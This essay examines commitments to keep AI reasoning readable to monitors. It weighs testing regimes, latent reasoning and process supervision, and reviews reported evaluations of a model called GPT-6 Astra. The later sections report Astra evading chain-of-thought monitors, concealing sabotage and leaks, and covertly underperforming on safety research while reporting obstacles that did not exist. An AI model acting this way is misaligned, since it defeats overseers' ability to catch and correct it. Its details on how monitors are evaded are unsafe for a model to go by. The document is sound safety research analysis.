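| 1,000 | 0.3% | less than 0.01% |

The last column matters if a company can retake the test. With 100 runs per test, a model whose true rate is 1% has about a 75% chance of passing at least one of three tests, even if the company's fixes between tests did nothing. A commitment therefore has to specify the number of runs, the highest acceptable rate and what happens to the results of earlier tests. Hubinger's short statement of the rule does not specify these.

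A model may also pass because it fails at the sabotage, or because it succeeds and the monitor catches it. If it completed the sabotage in only 40 of the 100 runs and the monitor caught all 40, the upper bound on the monitor's miss rate is about 7%, not 3%. If it never completed the sabotage, the company has learned that the model is not yet capable enough, but almost nothing about the monitor. The next model might then fail the test even though its reasoning is no harder to read. Testers should report separately how often the model completes the sabotage and how often the monitor catches it when it does. They should also report how often the monitor raises false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything would never miss anything.

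These bounds apply only to the tasks in the test and only while the monitor is running. One participant in the thread asked how the companies' argument could still be valid after recent incidents in which Anthropic and OpenAI had failed to monitor their systems adequately. In the attack on Hugging Face, by OpenAI's account, the monitor that would probably have caught OpenAI's agents was not running. A company could pass Hubinger's test and still have the same accident. The commitment should therefore explicitly require companies to run the tested monitor wherever the model works, although that is already a reasonable reading of "in practice".

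### How hard the testers try

Hubinger calls elicitation probably the trickiest question in his proposal. If testers make little effort, a model may fail at sabotage it could manage with some practice, and the company passes too easily. But a model trained against the monitor for long enough may learn to evade almost any monitor, and then no company passes. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, by Julian Schulz of Meridian Research, reviews experiments in which models evaded monitors more often as testers gave them more help, and evaded them completely after enough reinforcement learning (training that rewards success).

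The same rule can be a formality or a ban, depending on how much elicitation testers do. For example, a model might get away with sabotage in none of 100 runs when testers simply ask it to try, in 4 after some extra training, and in 60 after a lot. The company could honestly report any of these results.

Hubinger would begin by training the model to do the test's kind of sabotage task without triggering the monitor. He thinks current models would still fail. In the long run, he considers training directly against the monitor too demanding, and wants testers to put about as much pressure on the chain of thought as the model realistically experienced in its own training. This gives companies a reason to keep that pressure low, but somebody has to measure it, and Schulz describes rigorously comparing the pressure in testing with the pressure in training as an open problem.

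Schulz makes the difficulty of the test depend on what the monitor is for. If the monitor has to catch a model during wide use, testers should give the model every kind of help that a prompt could contain, because the model will probably encounter such help, including in published research. If the monitor only has to work while the developer examines the model before release, the test can be less demanding because the developer can control what the model reads. Hubinger's rule concerns models in use, so the stricter standard seems to apply.

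A model might also sandbag, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test. Testers make most elicitation mistakes, but a sandbagging model causes the false pass itself, and a more dangerous model has more reason to do so. Extra training can help by rewarding the model for revealing what it can do. However, the model might avoid the behaviour that the training is supposed to reward, and Schulz noted in October 2025 that nobody had yet shown empirically that the proposed countermeasures work.

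Redwood Research suggests getting a range of results by testing at several levels of elicitation, from a simple instruction, through an optimised one, to additional training. It thinks some training is necessary in case the model is sandbagging, but very heavy training may not be. A range is more informative than a single result and harder to manipulate. For a pass or fail decision, though, the company has to commit to one level, and it should do so before anyone sees the results.

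### When a model writes nothing readable

A test of outcomes can in principle cover a model that reasons entirely in its internal numbers. Schulz's roadmap describes what a developer would then have to show. His proposed safety case has two parts:

1. Without its chain of thought, the model can't cause a catastrophe.
2. If the chain of thought makes a catastrophe possible, the monitor can detect the dangerous reasoning in it.

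If a model might copy itself off its developer's servers, the developer would first show that the model can't do so without writing down intermediate steps, and then that the monitor flags those steps. The text doesn't have to faithfully report everything the model computes. It can include irrelevant remarks and leave out reasoning about harmless matters, as long as the model can't do the dangerous reasoning where the monitor can't detect it.

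Latent reasoning makes both parts harder. The first part may fail because a model that can take many more hidden steps may be able to do dangerous things without writing out its reasoning. For the second, there may be no text to monitor. Schulz still allows such designs if the model works with language, reasons over more than one pass, and leaves intermediate results that can be put into words.

A separate AI system could translate the main model's latent reasoning into ordinary words. The developer would let the main model reason in whatever form works best and run the translator only in high-risk situations, so most uses would keep the speed of latent reasoning. The translator would have its own weights and training, which would protect it from much of the pressure that makes a model's written reasoning look better than it is. In some designs, the main model could do the translating itself.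 Coconut, an experimental latent-reasoning system, can switch to ordinary words partway through, which gives some insight into its reasoning at that point.

The main model might still deceive the translator or collude with it. Schulz also lists telling a faithful translation from a plausible but wrong one as an unsolved problem. Hubinger's test avoids part of this problem by treating the translator as one more tool for the monitor. If the translations leave out sabotage, the monitor will miss some of it and the company will fail the test. This check is useful, but it provides little evidence about translations of reasoning unrelated to the tested tasks.

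If tests show that a model can hide its reasoning, Schulz says the developer can either retrain it with less of the pressure that encourages hiding or abandon safety cases that rest on chain-of-thought monitoring. A developer that abandons those safety cases would still need a different argument that the model is safe to use, for instance that other controls would stop it from causing harm or that good evidence shows it would not choose to.

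### Two looser wordings

In its January 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum also made its preference for readable reasoning conditional. It asked developers, "all else equal", to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". The Forum judged that these methods did not yet provide that much insight, but thought they might one day replace chain-of-thought monitoring or even outperform it.

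As an exit condition, this is stricter than Hubinger's in one way. An interpretability method would have to provide as much insight as the text does, presumably including insight into problems nobody had thought to test for. Hubinger requires only that the monitor catch sabotage using all its tools together.

It is a very weak promise, however, because developers consider latent reasoning when they expect it to perform better, so all else is not equal in the cases that matter. The Frontier Model Forum adds that other considerations may override its recommendations. For example, process supervision might prove to be the right approach even if it made models less monitorable. The Forum also asks developers to treat monitorability as a key safety feature, and suggests that they might turn down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much less legible.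 That case is easy, but the brief doesn't settle what to do about a large gain in capability that reduces legibility moderately, or how to measure "similar" insight.

Google treats chain-of-thought monitoring as a safeguard to add when a model becomes dangerous enough. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the idea in February of that year as a way to detect models using instrumental reasoning to work out how to undermine human control. In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* set out two levels. At the first, a model could evade basic oversight well enough that, without more safeguards, Google could not rule out a serious loss of control. Automated monitoring of the chain of thought was one possible safeguard. At the second, Google could not rule out such a loss even with monitoring. For a model able to reason effectively "in ways that cannot be monitored", further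 safeguards "may be warranted", and Google was still researching what they might be.

That was close to a condition for when to stop relying on the reasoning text, although Google called the whole section illustrative. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), no longer contains the second level or the sentence about reasoning that cannot be monitored. The first level remains under another name, and Google now assesses the risk periodically once a model reaches it. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without additional safeguards, it will add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring.

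The new text is firmer about the first level, where Google had previously said only that it "may" apply monitoring. But it no longer specifies when Google would have to recognise that monitoring had stopped working. If a model's reasoning is hidden, Google would now make a general judgment about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which it says often involves subjective analysis.

Under the current framework, Google can also accept the risk at this level if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed to cause significant harm. Hubinger's rule doesn't allow this, because testers consider only what the model could get away with. His approach is safer for models with hidden reasoning, since developers rely partly on written reasoning to judge a model's propensities.

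### Replies to the case for a fixed limit

Supporters of a fixed limit worry that a company will not give up a model it has already trained. People in the thread replied that the company can always fix the monitor or the model, and that clear evidence makes a design easier to remove from the next training run. These replies don't help much with a finished model that the company badly wants to use.

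Earlier testing would help more. Redwood Research wants companies to report on the monitorability of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This would include research prototypes, since a company can more easily stop work on a poorly monitorable design at that stage. Redwood also wants each company to publish in advance what evidence would convince it that a design does not reduce monitorability. Staff could still argue about whether a test was fair, but it would be harder for them to change the standard afterwards.

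The same reports could help with designs whose harm appears only over several generations. Redwood suggests comparing how much a new method improves a model's no-CoT capability with how much it improves its overall capability. A disproportionate gain in no-CoT capability is a warning even if the model still fails at sabotage. The comparison would be most useful across prototypes of different sizes, because it might reveal a steeper trend before the company commits to the design. It would not catch a trend that begins only at the largest scale.

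Tests for sabotage can't replace the chance discoveries that come from reading a chain of thought. Redwood Research proposes auditing games, which come closer. Researchers create a model with a known flaw. Investigators who haven't been told the flaw then use the chain of thought and other tools to work out what the model does wrong, what motivates it, when it happens and which kind of training caused it. Comparing results across architectures would show whether a new design makes unfamiliar problems harder to understand. Redwood warns that these experiments take much more work and that the flawed models may be hard to make realistic. The games also still rely on flaws that researchers invented.

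Hubinger's critic also mentions the argument that latent reasoning may make the worst kinds of misalignment more likely, such as scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. A greater tendency to scheme would not invalidate a pass, because the test already assumes that the model is trying to sabotage its developer, but it would increase the number of attempts. With an upper bound of 3%, a model that tries every day poses a much greater risk than one that tries once a year.

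Supporters of testing have the better case on ordinary scaling. A larger model may do more unwritten reasoning while staying within a limit on depth, but the test would still stop the company if the model could hide sabotage. One participant in the thread supported Hubinger's proposal for this reason, and doubted that anyone could write binding rules about "neuralese" or "training on the chain of thought" precise enough to enforce. The same participant acknowledged that the proposal acts partly as a cap on capabilities, because companies could not keep scaling up their models unless monitoring kept pace. That makes it more protective, but probably harder to get companies to sign.

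### Combining the two

Hubinger's critic asked whether a commitment could include both a test and a limit on architecture. The limit would rule out the most troubling designs before testing, which would reduce some of the reliance on the test and give interpretability researchers more time. The test would cover ordinary scaling and training pressure, which the limit does not address.

However, if a company must always satisfy both conditions, the combination loses Hubinger's built-in exit. A company with excellent tools for reading latent reasoning could pass every test and still not be allowed to use latent reasoning. The limit would need its own exit clause, and deciding when to invoke that clause would bring back the arguments about evidence that the limit was meant to avoid.

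A better commitment would use a model's architecture to decide how much evidence the company must produce. Every model would take the sabotage test. A design below an agreed depth would need nothing more, but a company could not use a deeper one until it had shown, on prototypes of several sizes, that its oversight still worked. Redwood Research makes a similar recommendation about disclosure, under which companies would say which designs could allow much more latent reasoning and what test results would show that those designs are not harder to monitor. It suggests reviews about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method produces a model with much greater hidden depth.

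A commitment that depends on test results lets a company give up legible reasoning, but puts the burden of proof on that company. Results from prototypes may still not hold for a much larger model. Redwood's version would also let each company write its own policy, including one that accepts a large loss of monitorability for better performance. To make it a commitment, companies would have to agree on the depth that triggers extra testing and on the results a design needs before they can use it.

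The critic also suggested a gentler option, in which companies publish their monitorability results without promising to reach a particular score. An outside party could check the methods and the unredacted results. With no pass mark, companies would have less reason to game the tests, and they could include experimental ones that are too unreliable to decide whether a model may be used. In an auditing game, for example, a red team plants misalignment in a model to see whether the company's auditors notice it. Such games could inform the decision to relax a limit on architecture long before anyone would trust them as a pass or fail test. Until then, the simpler sabotage test would determine which models a company may use.

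## The case for giving up legible reasoning

Limits on architecture and tests of oversight are both based on the assumption that readable reasoning is worth protecting for now. Few researchers argue outright that developers should abandon it. The case for abandoning it has to be put together from the arguments of people who each defend one part of that case, and most of them want to keep readable reasoning in other respects.

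### False assurance

Developers who read a harmless-looking chain of thought may trust the model more than they should. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?*, a forum post by the user loops, goes further, arguing that a model that reasons in numbers could be safer than an equally capable one that reasons in text. Loops thinks the main claim is about 80 percent likely to be false and asks readers to find the mistakes.

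The argument starts from the fact that training pressure on a model's answers also affects its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can happen even if the monitor used in training never sees the reasoning. The model may generalise from safe-looking answers to safe-looking thoughts. Those thoughts may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, in which case training reinforces them.

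Loops considers designs like Coconut, which pass hidden states from one step to the next instead of words. Because these states look nothing like answer text, Loops predicts that pressure on the answers will affect them less. Each state also replaces a whole sentence. Loops assumes that written reasoning will become unreadable anyway as models grow, and that a good tool could then decode one dense state more easily than a string of words with private meanings.

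Loops considers the compression the weakest point, because one state might hold several ideas at once. There is also little evidence. Public models of this kind are about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* found that two of them often didn't need their latent steps to reach an answer. Being able to read steps that a model doesn't need is little evidence that researchers could read the steps of a model that depends on them. In the discussion of Astra's architecture, a commenter who had worked with Huginn thought that looping might make a model easier to interpret than an ordinary model of the same depth. The commenter still expected it to be much worse for monitoring than written reasoning, because researchers could recover only single tokens, not a connected chain of thought.

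Developers can also reduce the spillover without giving up written reasoning. *Output Supervision* introduces two mitigations and describes the result as a Pareto improvement (a gain on one measure with no loss on another). Loops mentions using different weights for thinking and answering, which should protect both written and latent reasoning.

False assurance from a poor monitor does harm only if a company drops other checks because it trusts the model's written reasoning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model sabotages 20 of every 1,000 tasks and the company believes its monitor catches 16 of them. The company expects 4 bad tasks among the 984 that get through, or 0.4 percent. If the monitor catches only 4, then 16 of the 996 that get through are bad, or 1.6 percent. The company is underestimating the danger by a factor of four, but without the monitor the rate would be 2 percent.

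In practice, reading the chain of thought seems to help monitors a lot. OpenAI found that monitoring it worked far better than monitoring only actions and final outputs. The argument for giving up legible reasoning is a good reason for developers to measure how much their monitors miss, and not to treat a clean chain of thought as proof of good behaviour. It does not justify giving it up now, because the proposed replacement barely exists.

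### Process supervision as a rival safeguard

Process supervision rewards a model for the steps it takes to reach a result, unlike outcome supervision, which rewards only the result. A developer that has promised to put no training pressure on the chain of thought can't use process supervision on it, so the Frontier Model Forum allowed for an exception.

Process supervision used to be more popular. In the forum discussion of the 2025 position paper, the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton recalled that the safety community had agreed a couple of years earlier to prioritize it. He quoted Anthropic, which had written that it might be the most promising path to safe and transparent systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. It appealed partly because people would have to understand each step to reward it. OpenAI researchers had also found in 2023 that process supervision improved performance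 in mathematics, so the safer method seemed to involve no trade-off there.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who helped write the position paper asking developers to protect monitorability, remembers no such consensus. By his account, perhaps five to ten people at his company favoured process supervision for safety reasons, while many at OpenAI opposed it because they wanted to keep pressure off the chain of thought. Shah is still keen on process supervision, mainly for long tasks whose success is hard to define, and is its clearest named supporter in that discussion.

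*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 forum post, makes a broader case. It argues that all alignment training rewards some stand-in for good behaviour, such as a judge's approval of the answer, and tentatively suggests that developers should be more open to using the reasoning in training as well. Some ways of doing this look safer than others. The post cites Kaufmann and colleagues, who ask whether the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the result. If a coding task rewards the model for cheating and a monitor penalises it for writing about cheating, the model does best by cheating silently. Kaufmann and colleagues found that conflicting rewards of this kind reduced monitorability. They predicted that rewards for the reasoning would leave monitorability unchanged if they were unrelated to the reward for the result, and would improve it if they favoured the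 same behaviour.

This helps explain why OpenAI's training against a monitor backfired. Light training made the agents more capable and better aligned, but under heavier pressure they learned to hide their cheating. The post also cites Josh Levy's objection that the monitor had access to the agents' reasoning but not their actions. The agents could therefore satisfy it by hiding their intention to cheat. In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a model against two monitors, one for its reasoning and one for its output. The model could not use its reasoning to sabotage code more successfully without alerting the reasoning monitor.

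It remains unclear how much training pressure on chains of thought is too much. OpenAI once accidentally graded chains of thought during training, investigated, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the investigation removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had.

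The best reply is that a developer who trains on a monitor can no longer trust it as a test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* illustrates this with an example from Matt MacDermott. Suppose only 10 of every 100 models a developer might train would be aligned, and a test passes 90 percent of the aligned models and fails 90 percent of the others. Nine aligned models and nine misaligned ones pass. If the developer discards every model that fails, half of those left are aligned. If it instead trains its models to pass, and the test is easy to get around, they all pass but only about 10 percent are aligned.

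Bronson Schoen, whom the post also quotes, therefore wants a detector that plays no part in training. A developer can check the reasoning afterwards if it trains only on behaviour, but if it also trains on the reasoning, it has to check the model's internals with less proven tools. Schoen also expects companies to assume that a useful method is harmless until shown otherwise, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

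Daniel Kokotajlo would explore process and outcome supervision separately but thinks mixing them would be bad, and he doubts that process supervision alone can compete on capabilities. A commenter on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* agrees that mixing them would be bad but thinks a model trained with process supervision alone could in principle go far beyond human intelligence. If process supervision alone can't compete, companies will be tempted to mix the two.

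Process supervision also requires readable steps, so it doesn't support the case for latent reasoning. It is also hard to reconcile with loops's argument for putting less training pressure on the reasoning, since it applies more. It does support preparing to relax one promise, the one against training pressure. Developers could study process supervision on research models now and use it on frontier models once they have a trusted independent detector.

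### Looping as ordinary growth

If hidden computation is the problem, a rule against looped transformers seems arbitrary, because a company can get the same hidden computation from a deeper or larger model. Raschka makes this point in a short note on Astra, writing that reused layers add hidden computation "just as ordinary transformer layers do". In his longer article, he compares two ordinary models from OpenAI's previous generation, GPT-5.6 Luna and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna generates about 80 percent more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, but he doesn't think anyone seriously worries that Sol is much less interpretable as a result.

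Raschka disputes a news report about Astra but doesn't argue against a commitment to legible reasoning. He says the valid worry would be that looped models give misleading reasoning more often than ordinary ones, and he sees no strong evidence that they do.

A reader of *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggested that looping deserved no more concern than other ways of scaling up. The author agreed for models of equal depth but was still more worried about looping, because a company may be able to add passes after training, whereas extra layers make all of training slower and more expensive. The author therefore thinks a looped model with a hidden depth of 10,000 operations is much more likely to appear than an ordinary model of that depth.

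Some looped designs also break the comparison with ordinary layers. In an ordinary model, later tokens can look up the numbers stored for earlier ones only in layers above those that computed them. But a looped model can save memory by letting later passes overwrite what earlier passes stored. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* gives the example of a model with ten passes and storage for five:

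1. On one token, the sixth pass overwrites what the first pass stored.
2. On the next token, the first pass looks up that slot and finds a result that took six passes to compute.
3. That token builds on the result for several more passes and stores something deeper still.

Each token can lengthen the hidden chain by about five passes, so over 1,000 tokens the chain could reach roughly 5,000 passes, though no single token gets more than ten. The words written along the way could be filler. Huginn's developers described a scheme of this type. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing storage between passes, but according to Raschka the model performed worse, so they released it with separate storage.

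OpenAI has not said how Astra stores these numbers, or whether its factor of two refers to one token or a whole text. The cache-sharing post reports tests of models on long chains of arithmetic with no written reasoning. The chain length at which Astra succeeded half the time was about four times Sol's and seven times GPT-4's. Astra could guess some answers without doing every step, but it still led by roughly a factor of three on versions designed to defeat the obvious shortcuts. This is weak evidence about architecture, since better training could produce the same lead. One commenter also said that OpenAI's statements would border on lies if Astra did share its storage this way. But the results do suggest that the published depth figure is a poor guide to what Astra can do without written reasoning.

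A rule can limit opaque serial depth however a company obtains it, without singling out looping. Redwood Research proposes independently verified reports on this depth for all of a company's near-frontier models. The verifiers might not need to see the models' designs, because staff interviews and a whistleblower channel could be enough.

So the argument justifies not promising "no looping", but it gives no reason to abandon a limit on depth. It also implies that developers should rely less on larger models' chain of thought, whether or not the models loop.

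### Effort spent on a declining safeguard

Safety researchers have limited time, and companies will accept only so many costly restrictions. If written reasoning is going to stop being useful, the effort spent preserving it might do more good if spent developing its replacement. Models write out their reasoning because it improves their performance. When it no longer does, developers will face commercial pressure to drop it, with only their promise to keep it as a reason not to. Even when a model writes a great deal, the text doesn't show much of its computation, so developers will eventually need tools for reading internal states.

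Jakub Pachocki accepts much of the premise but doesn't conclude that OpenAI should stop protecting chain-of-thought monitoring, and strengthening it is a core goal of his research programme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* presents chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's primary bet while saying that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". Mowshowitz finds this combination alarming and wants people to fight for monitorability.

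The argument has some historical support. Hilton described the earlier preference for process supervision as a line of some kind, though never a hard red line. Companies went on to train reasoning models heavily on outcomes. Kokotajlo agreed with Shah that most safety people had never tried to hold that line, but he still thinks it is "good to defend lines even if they get blown past", unless doing so diverts effort from a better strategy.

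Whether a commitment to legible reasoning takes resources from other safety work depends on the kind of promise. A promise not to build very deep models takes little of an interpretability researcher's time, because it mainly constrains the people trying to make models more capable. Running monitorability tests on every model competes with other safety work for staff and computing power. The conflict would be serious if a company used those tests as a reason to put off that other work. Korbak and colleagues anticipated this to some extent when they asked for investment in monitoring "alongside existing safety methods".

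Delaying the move away from readable reasoning can also help develop its replacement. Several of the researchers who wrote the paper said when they announced it that the approach might not scale to superintelligence, even if such a system still reasoned in English. They hoped that a longer period of readable reasoning would let researchers do more science on capable models, practise safety techniques while the problem is easier, and get more useful work out of models that might be misaligned. Some of that work could go into the tools meant to replace readable reasoning.

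This is the best of the four arguments for preparing to give up the commitment. A company that expects written reasoning to become less useful should fund its replacement while it can still check the new tools against the text. OpenAI seems to be hiring people to work on both understanding monitorability and "preparing for potential losses" of it, judging by a recent job advertisement quoted in the Astra post. The argument would support giving up the commitment now only if keeping it were delaying a replacement that was nearly ready.

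## Whether monitorability has already fallen too far

Researchers can check new oversight tools against a model's written reasoning only while that reasoning is informative. A monitor can already learn much less from GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than it could from those of OpenAI's earlier models. A developer could respond by repairing the reasoning, trusting it less, giving up on it, or slowing down. The developer has to know what has gone wrong and why before choosing.

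### Finding the broken link

The five conditions that Davies and Bearman set for monitoring form a chain. Each can fail in its own way, and for each they want developers to report one indicator:

1. The text exists and the model needs it for complex reasoning. This fails if the reasoning moves into the model's internal numbers. Developers would give qualified outsiders access to the chain of thought and the architecture's specifications.
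2. People can read the text. This fails if the language drifts or becomes too compressed. Developers would report a legibility score on a standard rubric.
3. The text matches the computation. This fails if the model invents a justification afterwards or hides its reasons. Developers would report scores on a range of faithfulness tests.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour. This fails if the monitor is weak or the model evades it. Developers would report the share of harmful behaviour that gets past.
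5. Reading the text adds something to watching the actions. This fails if a monitor with both does no better than a monitor with the actions alone. Developers would report the difference.

One failure can lower several indicators at once. If a model starts writing very little, the monitor will miss more, and the text will add less to what the actions already show. Davies and Bearman's rule is to look for the earliest broken link, because that is where monitoring first failed. A developer that responded by improving the monitor would be working on the fourth link when the problem was in the first.

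The rule shows where the failure is but not what caused it. A looped architecture and a better-trained ordinary model can both weaken the first link, and they need different remedies. Davies and Bearman think it is useful to know that monitorability has fallen even if nobody can isolate the cause. That knowledge is useful as a warning, but a decision to end a commitment also requires some understanding of the cause.

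### How OpenAI measures monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, described OpenAI's tests in December 2025. Testers need to know what the model did before they can grade a monitor's answers, and Guan and colleagues establish this in three ways.

An intervention evaluation runs the same task with and without some change. For example, the change might be a note warning the model that it will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. If the answers get worse, the note must be the cause, and the monitor should find signs of its influence in the reasoning. A single wrong answer could be an honest mistake, so the evaluation compares rates over many runs.

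A process evaluation uses problems with only a few possible routes to the solution. If a model solves a maths problem that requires a certain theorem, it must have used the theorem, and the monitor has to detect that use. In an outcome-property evaluation, the result reveals the behaviour. If a coding task is impossible and the program passes its tests anyway, the model has cheated, and the monitor has to find evidence of the decision to cheat.

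The score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 95 percent scores 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

Unlike F1, a more common measure, this measure, called g-mean², does not depend on how often the model misbehaves. A monitor that correctly classifies 99 percent of bad runs and 99 percent of good ones has an F1 of 0.99 if half the runs are bad, but only about 0.66 if one run in a hundred is bad. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. Researchers can therefore use g-mean² to compare a well-behaved model with a badly behaved one, provided the well-behaved model misbehaves often enough to measure.

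The December results were mostly encouraging. Longer chains of thought were generally more monitorable, and reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale then in use. Monitors did much better with the reasoning alone than with the actions alone, and usually best with both. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the new reasoning also helped substantially in many tests. The exception was that larger models that reason briefly were less monitorable, which is the source of one version of the monitorability tax.

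Guan and colleagues also found that monitorability was "generally quite low" when monitors had only the actions or a short chain of thought, and the researchers doubted that anyone could safely rely on future systems under those conditions. That warning now looks more important than their main results. At the time, a developer could avoid those conditions by running its model at a higher reasoning effort.

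OpenAI later released part of this suite but left out the evaluations that use private or restricted data, so outsiders can repeat only some of the measurements.

### From 1.7 to 60.9 percent

Those tests measure what a monitor can detect when the model has no particular reason to hide anything. CoT controllability is a model's ability to shape its own chain of thought when instructed to, and OpenAI treats it as an early warning that a model may be able to hide things. OpenAI's test, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it all in lowercase or avoiding certain words.

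OpenAI announced the first results in March 2026 in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The low scores were reassuring because a model that can't avoid using capital letters in its reasoning probably can't omit a plan from it either.

Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave very different results. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 percent, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Press reports quoted these figures correctly. The figures are comparable because OpenAI gave all three models the same test and compared chains of similar length, which matters because longer chains are harder to control. The comparison may understate the change, since Astra's more compressed style fits more reasoning into the same number of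 tokens.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a separate controllability test for the card, in which Astra complied on 93 percent of samples and Sol on 48 percent. These two figures can be compared with each other but not with OpenAI's, and none of the five figures is an evasion rate.

Some of the rise in controllability may really be a rise in no-CoT capability, because a model can control its chain of thought more easily when it doesn't need the text to find the answer. In one example from the card, testers asked a trivia question and told the models not to think about it in their chains of thought. Astra followed the instruction by describing sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly, so it evidently didn't need the text to find the answer. OpenAI found that controllability and no-CoT capability were correlated.

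No-CoT capability also rose sharply. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Sol could solve half of competition maths problems that take humans 3.6 minutes, while Astra could solve half of those that take 30.9 minutes. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high because some of the problems could have been in its training data. OpenAI also reported a large increase in its own tests, including on tasks where the model had to give a number immediately and couldn't move its working into the answer.

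### Astra under ordinary conditions

OpenAI also ran Guan and colleagues' evaluations on Astra, using Sol as the monitor. The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths, both when it read only the chain of thought and when it saw everything. It did better on Astra when it saw only actions.

Most of the loss in monitorability comes from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, or sometimes none. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three sets of tasks, including SHADE-Arena. It remained in two others, one testing destructive actions and one containing health questions in which a patient offers an opinion. In those cases, the information that testers added changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to that information.

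Only some of the gain from watching actions is real. Astra's final answers do more often mention the information that influenced them. But in one SHADE-Arena task, Sol and Astra leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra concealed the leak more clumsily. OpenAI found no less intent to conceal in Astra than in Sol. A successor that is better at concealment could erase that part of the gain.

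### When testers ask it to evade

The next group of tests puts Astra under pressure. In most of them, testers instruct it to do something it shouldn't and then check which monitors detect the misbehavior.

| Test | Monitor that reads only the text | Monitor that also sees the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage in a copy of OpenAI's systems | Astra evades it much more often than Sol does | Evasion close to zero with a specialised monitor |
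| Breaking out of a restricted environment | Astra evades it, mostly at low reasoning effort | No evasion |
| Attacking a decoy system | Catches 100%, but substantially less if Astra knows about the monitor | Catches 100% |
| Failing dangerous-knowledge questions on purpose, with instructions to evade | Catches less than 11% | Catches close to 0% |
| Failing coding tasks on purpose, with instructions to evade | Catches none | Catches 2.1% |

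The last two rows of the final column show results for the first layer of the monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice. This layer also caught almost none of Sol's deliberate failures on the dangerous-knowledge questions, so its weakness there is not new. The specialised text monitor did get worse, since it caught nearly 100 percent of Sol's deliberate failures under the same instructions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

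The results in the table differ by whether the misbehaviour shows in the model's actions. Sabotage and break-outs involve actions that look bad, so a monitor can often catch them without reading any reasoning. A deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake, and a monitor can tell them apart only by reading the reasoning. Written reasoning has therefore lost the most value for detecting the kinds of misbehaviour that developers have the fewest other ways to catch. Combined monitoring can miss even sabotage. In one run that OpenAI published, its specialised monitor saw all of Astra's actions and still missed what Astra had done. Astra also sometimes avoided the highest level of alert from the monitoring system used in practice.

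These results show what Astra can do on request, but they are weak evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. The decoy test comes closest to measuring that. Testers told Astra to attack the decoy and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote substantially less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. In the dangerous-knowledge test, however, a similar remark made no noticeable difference.

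OpenAI also tested the limits of this evasion by giving Astra and Sol maths problems to solve secretly during software work. The problems take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Neither model solved them without a monitor noticing. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

That inference goes somewhat too far. A maths puzzle stands out in the middle of a software project, but most of the thinking behind a piece of sabotage could pass for ordinary engineering. A model might write out the technical steps because it needs to, but leave out their purpose, which it can keep in mind without writing it down. The test shows only that Astra can't disguise long reasoning that is plainly out of place, though this is still useful to know.

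Evidence from real use came in November. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's report that its researchers had noticed Astra, when working on safety research, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

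OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks that differed only in their descriptions. Astra met about 10 percent of the hidden marking criteria when testers called the work safety research and about 16 percent when they called it capabilities research. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that this was strategic, and thought Astra might find the tasks suspect but not want to refuse openly. If he is right, there may have been no secret plan for a monitor to find. But either way, researchers lost useful work and mostly could not tell why from the text.

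Under Davies and Bearman's rule, the first link is the one to examine. Astra still needs to write out its reasoning for long problems, but it can now do much more without writing. The second link is weaker but still holds, because AISI could generally understand the raw reasoning, though more phrases were unclear. The third now fails in a few kinds of task, and the fourth fails for deliberate underperformance. The fifth still holds. In the ordinary tests, monitors that could read the text did substantially better than monitors limited to actions, although the first group has got worse and the second has got better.

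So monitorability has fallen too far for a clean chain of thought to be good evidence that Astra is trying its best, but the text still has some use.

### Why it fell

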